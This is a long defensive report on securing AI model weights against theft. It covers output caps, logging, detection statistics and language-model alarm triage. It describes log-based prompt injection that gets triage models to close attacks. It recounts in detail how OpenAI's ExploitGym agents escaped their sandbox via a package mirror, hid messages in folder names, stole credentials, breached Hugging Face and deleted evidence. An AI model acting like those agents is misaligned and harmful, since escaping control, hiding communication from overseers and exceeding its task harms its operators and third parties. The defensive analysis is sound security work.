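| A shorter rewrite, then compression | 3.4 to 3.9 percent | 9 to 11 Mbit/s |

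In the last row, a very large service's outbound traffic falls to about 10 Mbit/s, and copying the uncompressed weights at that rate takes a month. Without any compression of customers' text, the same theft could take little more than a day.

Customers don't need special software for this. The company can compress answers inside the protected zone and restore them on its own servers outside before sending them on. Compression with a shared model keeps every word, so the drawbacks are extra computing and some delay, but a rewrite changes what the customer gets. Rinberg and colleagues found no loss of quality from choosing more compressible answers on a programming test and a mathematics test, where an answer is right or wrong. That is weak evidence about contracts or letters, in which the exact wording matters. They also observe that customers can't tell whether someone has altered an answer,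 which is a good reason for a company to tell them.

Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model attempts a problem, generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt for a larger model to answer, and revises its answer using the replies. The small model, Claude Haiku, corrected 23 to 72 percent of its mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, counting only problems that a larger Claude model had solved.

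Much of this improvement came from the small model having another try. In a control experiment it answered its own questions, so it received no information from the larger model, and it did almost as well:

| Test | Mistakes corrected, answering its own questions | Mistakes corrected, with ten bits from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28 percent | 37 percent |
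| Number theory (MATH, only 12 problems) | 67 percent | 72 percent |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 36 percent | 38 percent |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11 percent | 7 percent |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 7 percent | 8 percent |

The ten bits added about two percentage points on average across the eight tests. Customers would still get wrong answers to most of the problems they needed the larger model for, so this isn't yet a realistic way to serve them. Rinberg and colleagues propose using it only where the result is good enough, and otherwise falling back on a rewrite or on compression that keeps every word.

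A lower cap protects mainly against bulk copying. The thief in Brown and colleagues' text-only case needs 56 kbit/s on average, well under 10 Mbit/s. Smaller answers should also leave less room for hidden data, but neither paper measures how much. A company worried about this kind of theft therefore needs the output check as well as the cap.

### Images, voice and video

Text is the easy case. In the estimates of Brown and colleagues, a single image takes up as much data as 500 pages of text, and half an hour of high-definition video as much as 375,000 pages. With the same 200,000 accounts and the same hidden share, the theft speeds up accordingly:

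| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A slow theft is practical even if each user receives only one image, and with video the thief no longer needs to compress anything. The real times could be shorter, because Brown and colleagues kept the hidden share at 10 percent throughout, and they think images, sound and video may have room for more. The SL5 assumption that weights are much larger than legitimate output also fails for video. At five megabits per second each, 8,000 people watching generated video at the same time would together receive 3.6 terabytes, the size of the model, in 12 minutes.

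The other defences don't carry over easily to images and video. The output check and the text compression both depend on predicting a model's next token, and the experiments covered only text. Image and video files are already compressed, so compressing them further would save much less.

Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model and the image, voice or video generator on separate machines. The language model sends the generator a short text description across an internal boundary with a tight cap on outgoing data. Because only text crosses that boundary, the cap protecting the language model's weights can stay low even when customers receive a lot of video. The generator's own weights don't get this protection, which a company may be able to accept if losing them would do much less harm.

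Separation doesn't work for a model that produces both text and images, because its images have to cross the boundary too. A company could limit its most sensitive model to text and use a weaker model for images. Customers would lose a feature, but by Brown and colleagues' numbers, allowing one image per user per day cuts the time needed to steal a compressed copy of the model from six months to less than four days.

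## Collecting signals and telling intrusions from normal traffic

In the examples of slow theft, the outcome depended mostly on how soon the company noticed. To notice an intruder, it has to record what crosses its boundaries, keep the records where the intruder can't alter them, and find the few that matter among millions of harmless ones.

### What to record

The drug-discovery company needs six kinds of record:

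| Record | What it contains | Where it matters most | Who could erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection records | Which system contacted which, when and on what port | Around the sandboxes and the package mirror | Root on the machine, if the machine keeps them; otherwise whoever controls the network equipment or cloud account |
| Name lookups | Each domain name that a machine tried to turn into an address | Sandboxes and processing workers | Administrators of the name server |
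| Identity and permission calls | Logins, new tokens, approvals and changes to roles | The VPN, the gateway and the identity service | Administrators of the identity service or cloud account |
| Cluster control actions | Jobs started, secrets read and network rules changed | The training cluster | Cluster administrators |
| Host events | Programs started, files opened and commands run | Processing workers and staff laptops | Root on that machine |
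| Data volumes | Bytes that each account reads from storage or sends out of a zone | The weight store and the serving machines | Administrators of the storage system or boundary device |

The company needs all six because each step of an intrusion tends to leave traces in a different system. Suppose a customer's file compromises one of the processing workers. The host events include the worker starting a command shell that its job doesn't require, and the connection records include an attempt to reach the cloud's metadata service. If the attempt succeeds, the identity records soon show a token being used from a new location. The volume counts rise once the intruder starts copying data.

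Connection records and volume counts work even on encrypted traffic, because they don't depend on its contents. Name lookups can give an earlier warning, because a machine normally looks up a name before it connects. The name server records the lookup even if a firewall then blocks the connection. An intruder can also use lookups to send data out, by putting it in long made-up names that the name server passes on to a server the intruder runs.

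Shared services can hide the source of a request. When the package mirror fetches a file for a sandbox, the outer firewall records only the mirror's address. The mirror must therefore record which sandbox made the request, what it requested and where the mirror fetched it from. Otherwise, the company might see a strange connection from the mirror and have to consider thousands of sandboxes as its possible source.

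*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, lists eleven tasks that federal agencies' logs must support, including finding out who performed an action, how much data an incident affected, and how the attacker got in and moved around. The company can test its own logs against the list by imagining an intrusion and checking whether they would be enough for each task.

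A company that can't collect all its logs at once has to choose which to collect first. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), by ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and agencies from eight other countries, ranks log sources for an ordinary company. Critical systems come first, then internet-facing services and identity servers, with user computers in tenth place. The ranking has no entry for training clusters or model servers, which an AI company should count among its critical systems. Analysts search logs and receive alarms in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. Another official guide, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, has separate advice on containers, databases and Linux machines, which make up much of an AI environment.

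### Keeping records out of an intruder's reach

If an intruder has root on a machine, the company has to assume that the machine's records are incomplete or false. ASD's ACSC notes that some attackers delete local logs to avoid detection and hinder the response. The machine should therefore send each record to a separate log server within seconds. This is the only way to keep a disposable worker's records, because the local copies disappear when the company deletes the worker.

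The log server should accept new records but not let senders change or remove old ones. It also needs different administrators from the training cluster. A storage lock that prevents anyone from deleting a record before a set date protects the logs even from the log server's administrators. OMB also wants agencies to hash their logs regularly to detect alterations. At its highest level, it wants them to require two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs. The company should keep the hashes on another system, since an intruder who can rewrite a log can also recalculate its hash.

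These measures protect only records already sent. An intruder with root access can stop a machine from sending more, or make it send false ones. The company should treat an unexpected stop in records as an alarm, and compare the machine's own records with those collected outside it. If a network card counts 40 gigabytes leaving a machine whose own log shows no activity, someone should investigate.

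The log server is also a shared service that every zone can reach, including the sandboxes, and it processes text written by untrusted code. A flaw in its software could let an intruder into the records or onto the analysts' machines. The sandboxes should therefore have their own collection server. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the architecture CISA published in August 2026 treats logging as a critical system whose compromise can prevent detection and corrupt evidence. CISA also advises against keeping the only copy of an event in the SIEM, because processing on arrival may discard details that investigators need later.

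Federal agencies must keep their logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. That may be too short, since ASD's ACSC warns that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months. The drug-discovery company would need little storage to keep its logs that long. Ten million events a day at 500 bytes each come to five gigabytes, so 18 months of logs take up 2.7 terabytes, only a little more than its model. A large laboratory might produce thousands of times as much and have to choose what to keep. It could keep identity records and volume counts, which are small, for years and discard most of the detailed host events sooner.

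### Four ways to detect an intrusion

A signature describes something the company already knows to be bad. For example, it can flag a processing worker that tries to contact the cloud metadata service, which the company has blocked and no worker needs. The credential-stealing program that the *InferD* decoy captured could get past some scanners, but the connection records would still have shown its attempt to contact the service. Signatures are fast and easy to explain to an analyst, but they miss new methods and intruders who use the administrators' own tools. ASD's ACSC gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that relied almost exclusively on programs already present in its victims' networks.

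A baseline describes normal behaviour, and the system raises an alarm when activity departs from it. If a serving machine has only ever contacted the gateway, the weight store and the log server, a connection to a staff laptop is suspicious even though no signature matches it. Baselines can catch new attacks and the misuse of valid accounts. But *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) warned that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept hostile behaviour as normal. For machines with a fixed job, the company can avoid this by writing the baseline from its list of permitted connections and having a person approve any change.

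A volume threshold raises an alarm when total traffic passes a fixed amount. It complements the cap, which limits speed at any moment, by limiting how long anyone can use the spare capacity. Suppose the company, whose text answers come to about 150 megabytes a day, sets the alarm at 300 megabytes a day. A thief using the full 100 kbit/s cap could send out a compressed copy in 58 days, but would set off the alarm on the first day. A thief who stays below the threshold can send only about 150 megabytes a day, so the same copy would take almost 14 months.

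A fixed alarm threshold works less well where normal traffic volumes vary a lot. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated attacks on a network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Detectors that ignored the time of day raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 cases of unusual bulk copying between sites. Comparing each volume with the usual volume for that hour helped find 29 of 39 bulk thefts. Canale added this comparison after seeing what the detectors had missed, so that result is probably optimistic.

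A decoy is something that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. The company could put a fake checkpoint in the weight store, or leave a credential on its processing workers that grants no access but raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Decoys produce very few false alarms if the company excludes them from backups and security scans. They also work in test sandboxes, where operators need to know if a model tries to use a credential it finds. However, an intruder who already knows which file to take may never come across a decoy, so an untouched decoy is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

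### Why research clusters are harder to monitor

A serving machine runs one program for weeks at a time. It contacts a few known systems, its traffic rises and falls with customers' working hours, and it changes only when the company releases an update. Its baseline can be strict, because almost any new program or destination needs an explanation. Serving becomes less regular if the model can browse the web or run code for customers, so those tools should run on separate machines.

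New programs and large transfers are normal on a research cluster. Researchers install packages and copy datasets at midnight, and models write and run code that nobody has seen before, so an alarm for every new program would be useless. In Canale's simulation, a system that combined several signals detected 70 percent of attacks that used new malicious programs. When the simulated company also installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the share fell to 5 percent, because a new program no longer stood out.

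The company should therefore rely less on what is usual in its research cluster and more on rules that hold for every experiment. For example, no sandbox should contact the internet, and nobody should use the decoy credential. The company can also ask researchers to declare which datasets and destinations each job needs when they submit it. The monitoring system then compares each job with its declaration, which is much more informative than comparing it with last week's experiments.

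### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99 percent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. A second check examines the flagged events. It catches 95 percent of the hostile events among them and wrongly passes on 1 percent of the harmless ones.

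| Stage | Hostile events | Harmless events | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the detector | 9.9 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second check | 9.4 | 100 | About 1 in 12 |

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (hostile × detection rate) ÷ (hostile × detection rate + harmless × false-positive rate)

Because harmless events outnumber hostile ones a million to one, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. A perfect detection rate would add only 0.1 real alarms a day. To make half of the first detector's alarms real, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

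In 2000, Axelsson considered a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusive record could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At that rate of false alarms, catching only 70 percent of the intrusive records would still leave 58 percent of alarms real. He expected operators to lose faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills.

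Security teams now work under much worse conditions than Axelsson thought tolerable. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes using cooperating language models to sort alarms, cites research putting the share of false alarms near 99 percent and industry reports putting it at 40 to 45 percent. The gap may partly reflect different definitions of a false alarm, since an alarm can correctly flag an unusual event that turns out to be harmless.

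The one-in-12 figure holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from nightly checkpoint copies that both checks flag. All 1,000 remain after the second check, along with 90 of the others, and about one remaining alarm in 117 is real. The second check should therefore use different evidence. If the first measures traffic volume, the second could test whether an approved job was running at the time.

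The company can also tolerate missing some hostile events, because an intrusion usually causes several. A strict rule might catch only 30 percent of hostile events but wrongly flag just one harmless event in a million. It would raise about 13 alarms a day, three of them real. If the day's ten hostile events all belonged to one intrusion and the rule missed each one independently, it would still have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. In practice, an attack method that evades the rule once will probably evade it every time, so the company needs several strict rules of different kinds.

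### Combining weak signals

A system can also add up signals that are too weak to justify an alarm by themselves. Canale compared ways to do this on a simulated company of 200 people that produced about 415,000 events a day. The simulation included 26 kinds of attack. The last column below shows how many attacks each method found if analysts would accept only ten false alarms a day:

| Method | False alarms per day | Attacks found | Found within ten false alarms a day |
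|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73 percent | None |
| Baselines | 317 | 56 percent | 7 percent |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless behaviour | 62 | 60 percent | 52 percent |
| Those rules and baselines, combined for each person or machine | 11 | 63 percent | 63 percent |
| The same, also combined across linked people and machines | 19 | 71 percent | 71 percent |

The combined methods give every person, device and job a risk score between 0 and 1. A signal with weight w changes the score r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and the score halves every six hours. Signals from rules that fire often get less weight. For example, a signal of strength 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day has a weight of 0.4. Two such signals in quick succession raise a score of 0 to 0.64, and a third raises it to 0.78, above the alarm level of 0.7.

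Passing part of a signal's weight to linked people and machines helped most with attacks that crossed several systems. It raised the share of these attacks detected from 62 to 81 percent within the limit of ten false alarms a day. This works only if the logs identify the same person or device consistently. When Canale removed the list that matched devices to their owners, one of the combined methods produced 64 percent more false alarms.

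These results come from a simulated network with nearly perfect logs, and the system does worse under harder conditions. When the number of people and the traffic grew tenfold, one combined method found about half as many attacks within the same limit. The best method's detection rate fell from 97 to 30 percent on kinds of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. In a set of real login records, the methods found the staged attack within the limit only once. The ranking of the methods is therefore more useful than the percentages.

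### Letting language models sort alarms

A language model could provide the second check by reading each alarm, searching the logs and deciding whether an analyst should see it. Hugging Face already uses a model this way, and credits it with helping to flag the July 2026 intrusion. One success doesn't reveal how many attacks such a system misses, and three studies from 2026 measured that with very different results:

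| System | Attacks missed | Harmless alarms sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best of five common approaches | 91 of 225 (40 percent) | 1 of 1,022 |
| GPT-4.1, redesigned procedure | 7 of 225 (3 percent) | 12 of 1,022 (1 percent) |
| GPT-5 with selected evidence | 3 of 55 (5 percent) | 0 of 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with selected evidence | 1 of 55 (2 percent) | 7 of 80 (9 percent) |
| Gemini 4, free to close any alarm | 12 of 39 (31 percent) | About 10 percent |
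| Gemini 4, with fixed limits on what it may close | 0 of 127, then 4 of 128 in a repeat | About 33 percent |

The first two rows come from Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed a recorded four-day attack and had the model search for its own evidence. The model often treated an empty search result as proof of safety. In one common approach, it dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alarms when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when they found something. Asking it to review its own decision made its results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones.

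Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than to pass it on. This cut the missed attacks to 3 percent, and a small open model did almost as well with the same procedure. However, they tested the design on the same alarms that had revealed the old problems. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from scans of websites, so the results provide little evidence about an intruder who is already inside.

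The middle two rows come from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), in which each model received the relevant network recording along with the alarm. This is easier than searching a whole company's logs, and the sample was small. A model that correctly dismisses 80 harmless alarms in a row could still have a true error rate of almost 4 percent, which would mean nearly 400 false alarms a day for the drug-discovery company.

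Attacks also made up 18 and 41 percent of the alarms in these two tests, a much larger share than they would in real use. If the redesigned GPT-4.1 system kept its error rates on the company's 10,000 daily alarms, it would send analysts about 10 real alarms and 117 false ones. About one in 13 would be real, which is close to the result calculated earlier for the second check.

Canale's study, in the last two rows, gives the clearest reason for caution. When Gemini 4 could close any alarm, it removed about 90 percent of the false ones from the analysts' queue, but also almost a third of the detected attacks. Results were better when high-risk alarms went straight to analysts and the model could close the rest only if it reported at least 90 percent confidence. In the first test, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, so the good result came mostly from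 the fixed rules.

Training a model to sort alarms can also make it miss more attacks. Canale gave a small model one point for closing a false alarm and half a point for sending an attack to an analyst, and took away one point for closing an attack. Under these rewards, the model expects to score more by closing an alarm than by sending it to an analyst whenever the chance of an attack is below 40 percent. The model wrongly closed 36 percent of the alarms from unfamiliar kinds of attack before this training, and between 43 and 86 percent afterwards. Canale thinks the rewards may explain the change but couldn't test this directly.

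Attackers can also influence the model through the logs, because web addresses, attempted usernames and many other fields contain whatever the sender typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that misleading text in synthetic logs succeeded against GPT-4o mini 26.6 percent of the time on average, and 11.8 percent of the time with the strongest defence tested. In Canale's tests, the most effective text gave a plausible excuse for the activity, such as authorised maintenance. An attacker who could see the verdict and try again up to eight times got a small Gemini model to close 56 percent of the attacks that it had not already closed by mistake. Gemini 4 was more resistant, closing 17 percent after one attempt and no more than that after four.

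The company should therefore not let a model dismiss an alarm based on an explanation an attacker could have written. If a log entry mentions authorised maintenance, the model should have to find the approval in a system the suspected machine can't change. The company also needs to keep the original records with the model's verdict. According to Help Net Security, CISA's architecture treats such verdicts as derived data and calls for human review of actions with serious consequences.

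### Judging a monitoring system

Four measures show most of what a company needs to know about its monitoring:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of boundaries whose records reach the log server and can raise an alarm | The missing boundary may be the most important one |
| Time to detection | Time from the first hostile action to the start of an investigation | It leaves out intrusions that nobody has found |
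| Alarms per analyst | Alarms each day, divided by the analysts on duty | It also falls when a detector breaks |
| Test intrusions noticed | Share of staged attacks that analysts notice without a warning | The tests may resemble attacks that the rules already cover |

OMB's highest coverage level requires an agency to have 95 percent of a system's equipment in its inventory and collect logs from 95 percent of that inventory, which could leave almost 10 percent of the equipment without logs. The lowest passing level requires 70 and 50 percent, so an agency could meet it with logs from only 35 percent of the equipment. The company should measure coverage of its boundaries as well as its machines. If it monitors five of the six permitted connections in its earlier list, its coverage is 83 percent, but the unmonitored one could be the package mirror's connection to the internet.

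OMB asks for timely collection of logs but sets no target for detection time. The company can base its own target on how fast an intruder could do harm. If copying the model over a given route takes four and a half hours, a weekend alarm that nobody reads until Monday comes too late to stop it. Detection time should include delays in collecting the logs and the time an alarm spends in the queue.

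The company can base its alarm limit on how much time its analysts have. If each alarm takes 15 minutes, an analyst who spends six hours a day on alarms can handle 24. The 109 daily alarms left after the second check would need five analysts, while the 10,000 from the first detector would need more than 400. If three analysts appear to keep up with 109 alarms a day, they are probably closing some without investigating them properly.

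Staged attacks are the best check on the other three measures, but a few of them give only a rough estimate. If analysts notice 17 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. The choice of attacks matters even more. Canale's figure fell from 97 to 30 percent on unfamiliar kinds of attack. People who don't write the detection rules should therefore design the tests.

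## Responding to an alarm: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The people who receive it, often at night or at the weekend, have incomplete information, and the safest response may interrupt expensive work. A company should therefore decide in advance what these people must do and what they may do without asking anyone.

### Seven steps

| Step | What the company does | Common mistake |
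|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Compares the alarm with a record that the suspected machine can't alter | Waiting for proof of harm |
| Set severity | Works out what an intruder could reach from there | Counting only the damage so far |
| Contain | Pauses jobs, cuts connections and suspends accounts | Blocking one route and leaving others open |
| Preserve evidence | Copies logs, disks and memory before anyone cleans up | Deleting the machine |
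| Replace credentials | Cancels everything that the affected machines could read | Cancelling only what the intruder visibly used |
| Rebuild | Starts new machines from clean copies and closes the way in | Restoring the connection that the intruder used |
| Notify | Tells customers, suppliers, other victims and the police | Waiting until the investigation is complete |

Suppose the drug-discovery company's records show a processing worker trying to reach the cloud's metadata service. An analyst can confirm this within a minute, because the control that blocked the attempt is outside the worker. She should rate the attempt as severe even though it failed, because success would have given the intruder cloud credentials. She then pauses the worker instead of deleting it, which stops the hostile code and preserves its memory.

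The steps overlap, but the order of some of them matters. If the company replaces a password while the intruder still controls the machine that uses it, the intruder gets the new password too. Signing keys, which systems use to mark tokens as genuine, need particular care because a thief who has one can make new tokens after the company cancels the old ones. In July 2026 intruders stole signing keys from both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

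The company also has to name who can make each decision. After the July incident, OpenAI began writing down who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The restart approval is easy to forget because people are eager to get back to work once the damage seems repaired.

### Outline of the incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models without the safeguards in its public products, as agents that work through many steps using tools. The set included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

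The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all reach Artifactory, the JFrog software that served as OpenAI's package mirror, and Artifactory could reach the internet. The agents left the test environment through Artifactory and also used it to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, some 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

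| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages through Artifactory and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of Artifactory and scanned the network | OpenAI investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory | OpenAI found the compromise and rebuilt the service |
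| 8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Continued inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face published a notice, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
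| 20–21 July | Lost their remaining access | The companies matched their evidence, and OpenAI announced its role |

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep inside OpenAI's research environment. A port sweep checks the same network port on many machines to find out which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test and discovered that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

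The detection worked, but the responders failed to act on it. They knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and exploring systems outside their task. They apparently didn't know that agents had created two accounts with administrator powers in Artifactory the previous evening. Their decision is partly understandable, because a hacking test is bound to produce signs of hacking and staff get used to them. But this sweep wasn't aimed at the test's own targets, as the expected hacking would be.

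OpenAI could have paused the test for a day, or let it run but cut Artifactory off from the internet. It could also have checked Artifactory's list of users, where the two new accounts would have stood out. Instead, the agents kept their administrator access for another eight days. They began running their own commands inside Artifactory on 29 June, and their traffic brought the service down on 4 July.

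By a rough calculation, if a pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and an uncontrolled breach costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.4 percent. Stopping this one test wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, however, because agents in later tests carried it out. To prevent it, OpenAI would also have had to close the route through Artifactory during the pause.

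### The rebuild of 5 July

While restoring Artifactory on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised storage areas and add-ons that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times here are UTC), took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory was running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after the incident was opened.

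That was fast, and the team handled several steps well. It removed the credential that many test jobs had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also wiped the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

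At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached a public website. The repairs had closed the path agents had used to become administrators, but Artifactory could still fetch material from the internet, and the agents found another way to make it fetch material for them. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, where they hid messages in folder names.

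The responders had clear evidence of a complete takeover of Artifactory but lacked important context. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The on-call staff had learned of the message board again on 27 June. The leaders of the July response didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, so they repaired a compromised service without treating the case as a sandbox escape.

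OpenAI had at least three alternatives. It could have kept the cybersecurity tests off until someone had searched for other routes, or brought Artifactory back with no internet connection and copied approved packages into it. The easiest would have been to restart as planned, with an alarm on every attempt to contact an outside address through Artifactory. Three such attempts failed at 12:56 on 6 July, before the cybersecurity tests had resumed and 35 hours before one succeeded, so an alarm would have shown that something was still testing the route.

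Restarting on 7 July saved a few days of testing but led to a much longer interruption. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally published, and used them to upload harmful datasets. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, one of these datasets made a processing worker expose secrets from its environment. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on a worker. By OpenAI's count, they went from one worker to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and ran code on a total of 41 workers.

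Much of that speed came from ordinary mistakes. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the company's technical timeline. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, singles out a shared account that had full administrator rights in several clusters because of an old configuration error. The agents obtained the account's credential at 22:43 on the Saturday, about six and a half hours after their first command. They also found a key that let them join Hugging Face's VPN.

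Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion through a combination of signals that its alarm-sorting model had picked out, but the detection came late. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity or connected them in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that defences had blocked many suspicious requests over several days and nobody reacted. Monitoring systems often file blocked requests as informational.

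Blocked requests are easy to overlook because they have done no harm and a large website blocks many every day. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts had obscured the route that worked. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising an alert's priority when the number of blocked attempts jumps, which would probably have helped here.

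The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access and almost 58 hours after the first worker exposed its secrets. If a responder had isolated the workers two hours after the first command, the agents would not yet have had the shared administrator account or full control of an underlying machine, which they gained by 19:53. Isolating the workers would have interrupted a public service on a Saturday evening, and it would not have been enough on its own, because the agents had been sharing stolen credentials since early that morning.

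Hugging Face went on to make these repairs:

- It closed the flaws in dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised machines.
- It replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters and blocked the workers' access to the metadata service.
- It checked its published software for tampering and found none.
- It changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

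The last repair would be useful elsewhere too. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fell on a Saturday and two Sundays. Software agents work at the same speed all week, so a company with few staff on duty at weekends gives them two days' head start.

### Why a local model did the forensic work

Hugging Face's best evidence came from the sandbox that the agents used to direct the attack. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left this sandbox open to the internet, and the agents took it over before entering Hugging Face's network. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Another company should arrange such access through the hosting provider or the police, since entering somebody else's machine without permission may be illegal.

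Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs and its own. About 7,700 of them took place on the Saturday. An analyst who spent three minutes on each action would need 880 hours, or 22 working weeks. Hugging Face used language models instead and finished within hours a job that it would have expected to take days.

The first models the investigators tried refused much of the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators had to send the models real attack commands and malicious programs to find out what the attackers' code did. An attacker who wanted help with the same code might send almost identical text, and the provider's safeguards couldn't distinguish the two.

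Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so no outside provider could block the requests. This also kept the working credentials in the logs inside the company.

The agents had split up, compressed and encrypted the data they stole, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed credentials. The investigators found the rest by decoding the data with the local model. A company that replaced only the credentials from the simple search would have left the other three quarters usable. It is safer to replace every credential an affected machine could read, whether or not it appears in a log.

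Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable local model and have it ready before an incident, and stresses that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The drug-discovery company could do this cheaply, since it already owns the hardware. It should keep the model on machines outside the clusters it might have to investigate, and test it on old attack logs. As with alarm sorting, an analyst should check the model's conclusions against the original records. The company could instead use verified access to a hosted model, if a provider offered it, but would then have to send the stolen credentials outside.

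### Five and a half hours on 19 July

While Hugging Face was cleaning up, agents were still active inside OpenAI's network. They had stolen Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, and agents in a later test found a copy that the first group had left in Artifactory's storage. A monitoring tool finally raised an alert on 19 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool reports unusual identity requests from accounts belonging to Artifactory |
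| 14:43 | Agents steal cloud credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine that runs Artifactory's container |
| 16:35 | Agents create a container with extensive privileges |
| 16:48 | Agents create another Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:11 | Agents delete containers and disks that they had created |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym tests |
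| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account |

At 12:03 the responders knew that some accounts were behaving strangely, but confirming the alarm took time because OpenAI connected this behavior to ExploitGym only later. The responders did have reason to rate the alarm as severe from the beginning, because ExploitGym agents had taken over the same service two weeks earlier and Hugging Face had just announced an attack by autonomous agents.

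The obvious alternative was to suspend Artifactory's accounts or disconnect the service before investigating. That would have stopped researchers from installing packages on a Sunday afternoon. The delay let the agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, which an intruder might use to hide its activity from the defenders. If each secret takes ten minutes to replace, replacing them all would take about 160 hours. The agents' cleanup at 17:11 may also have destroyed evidence.

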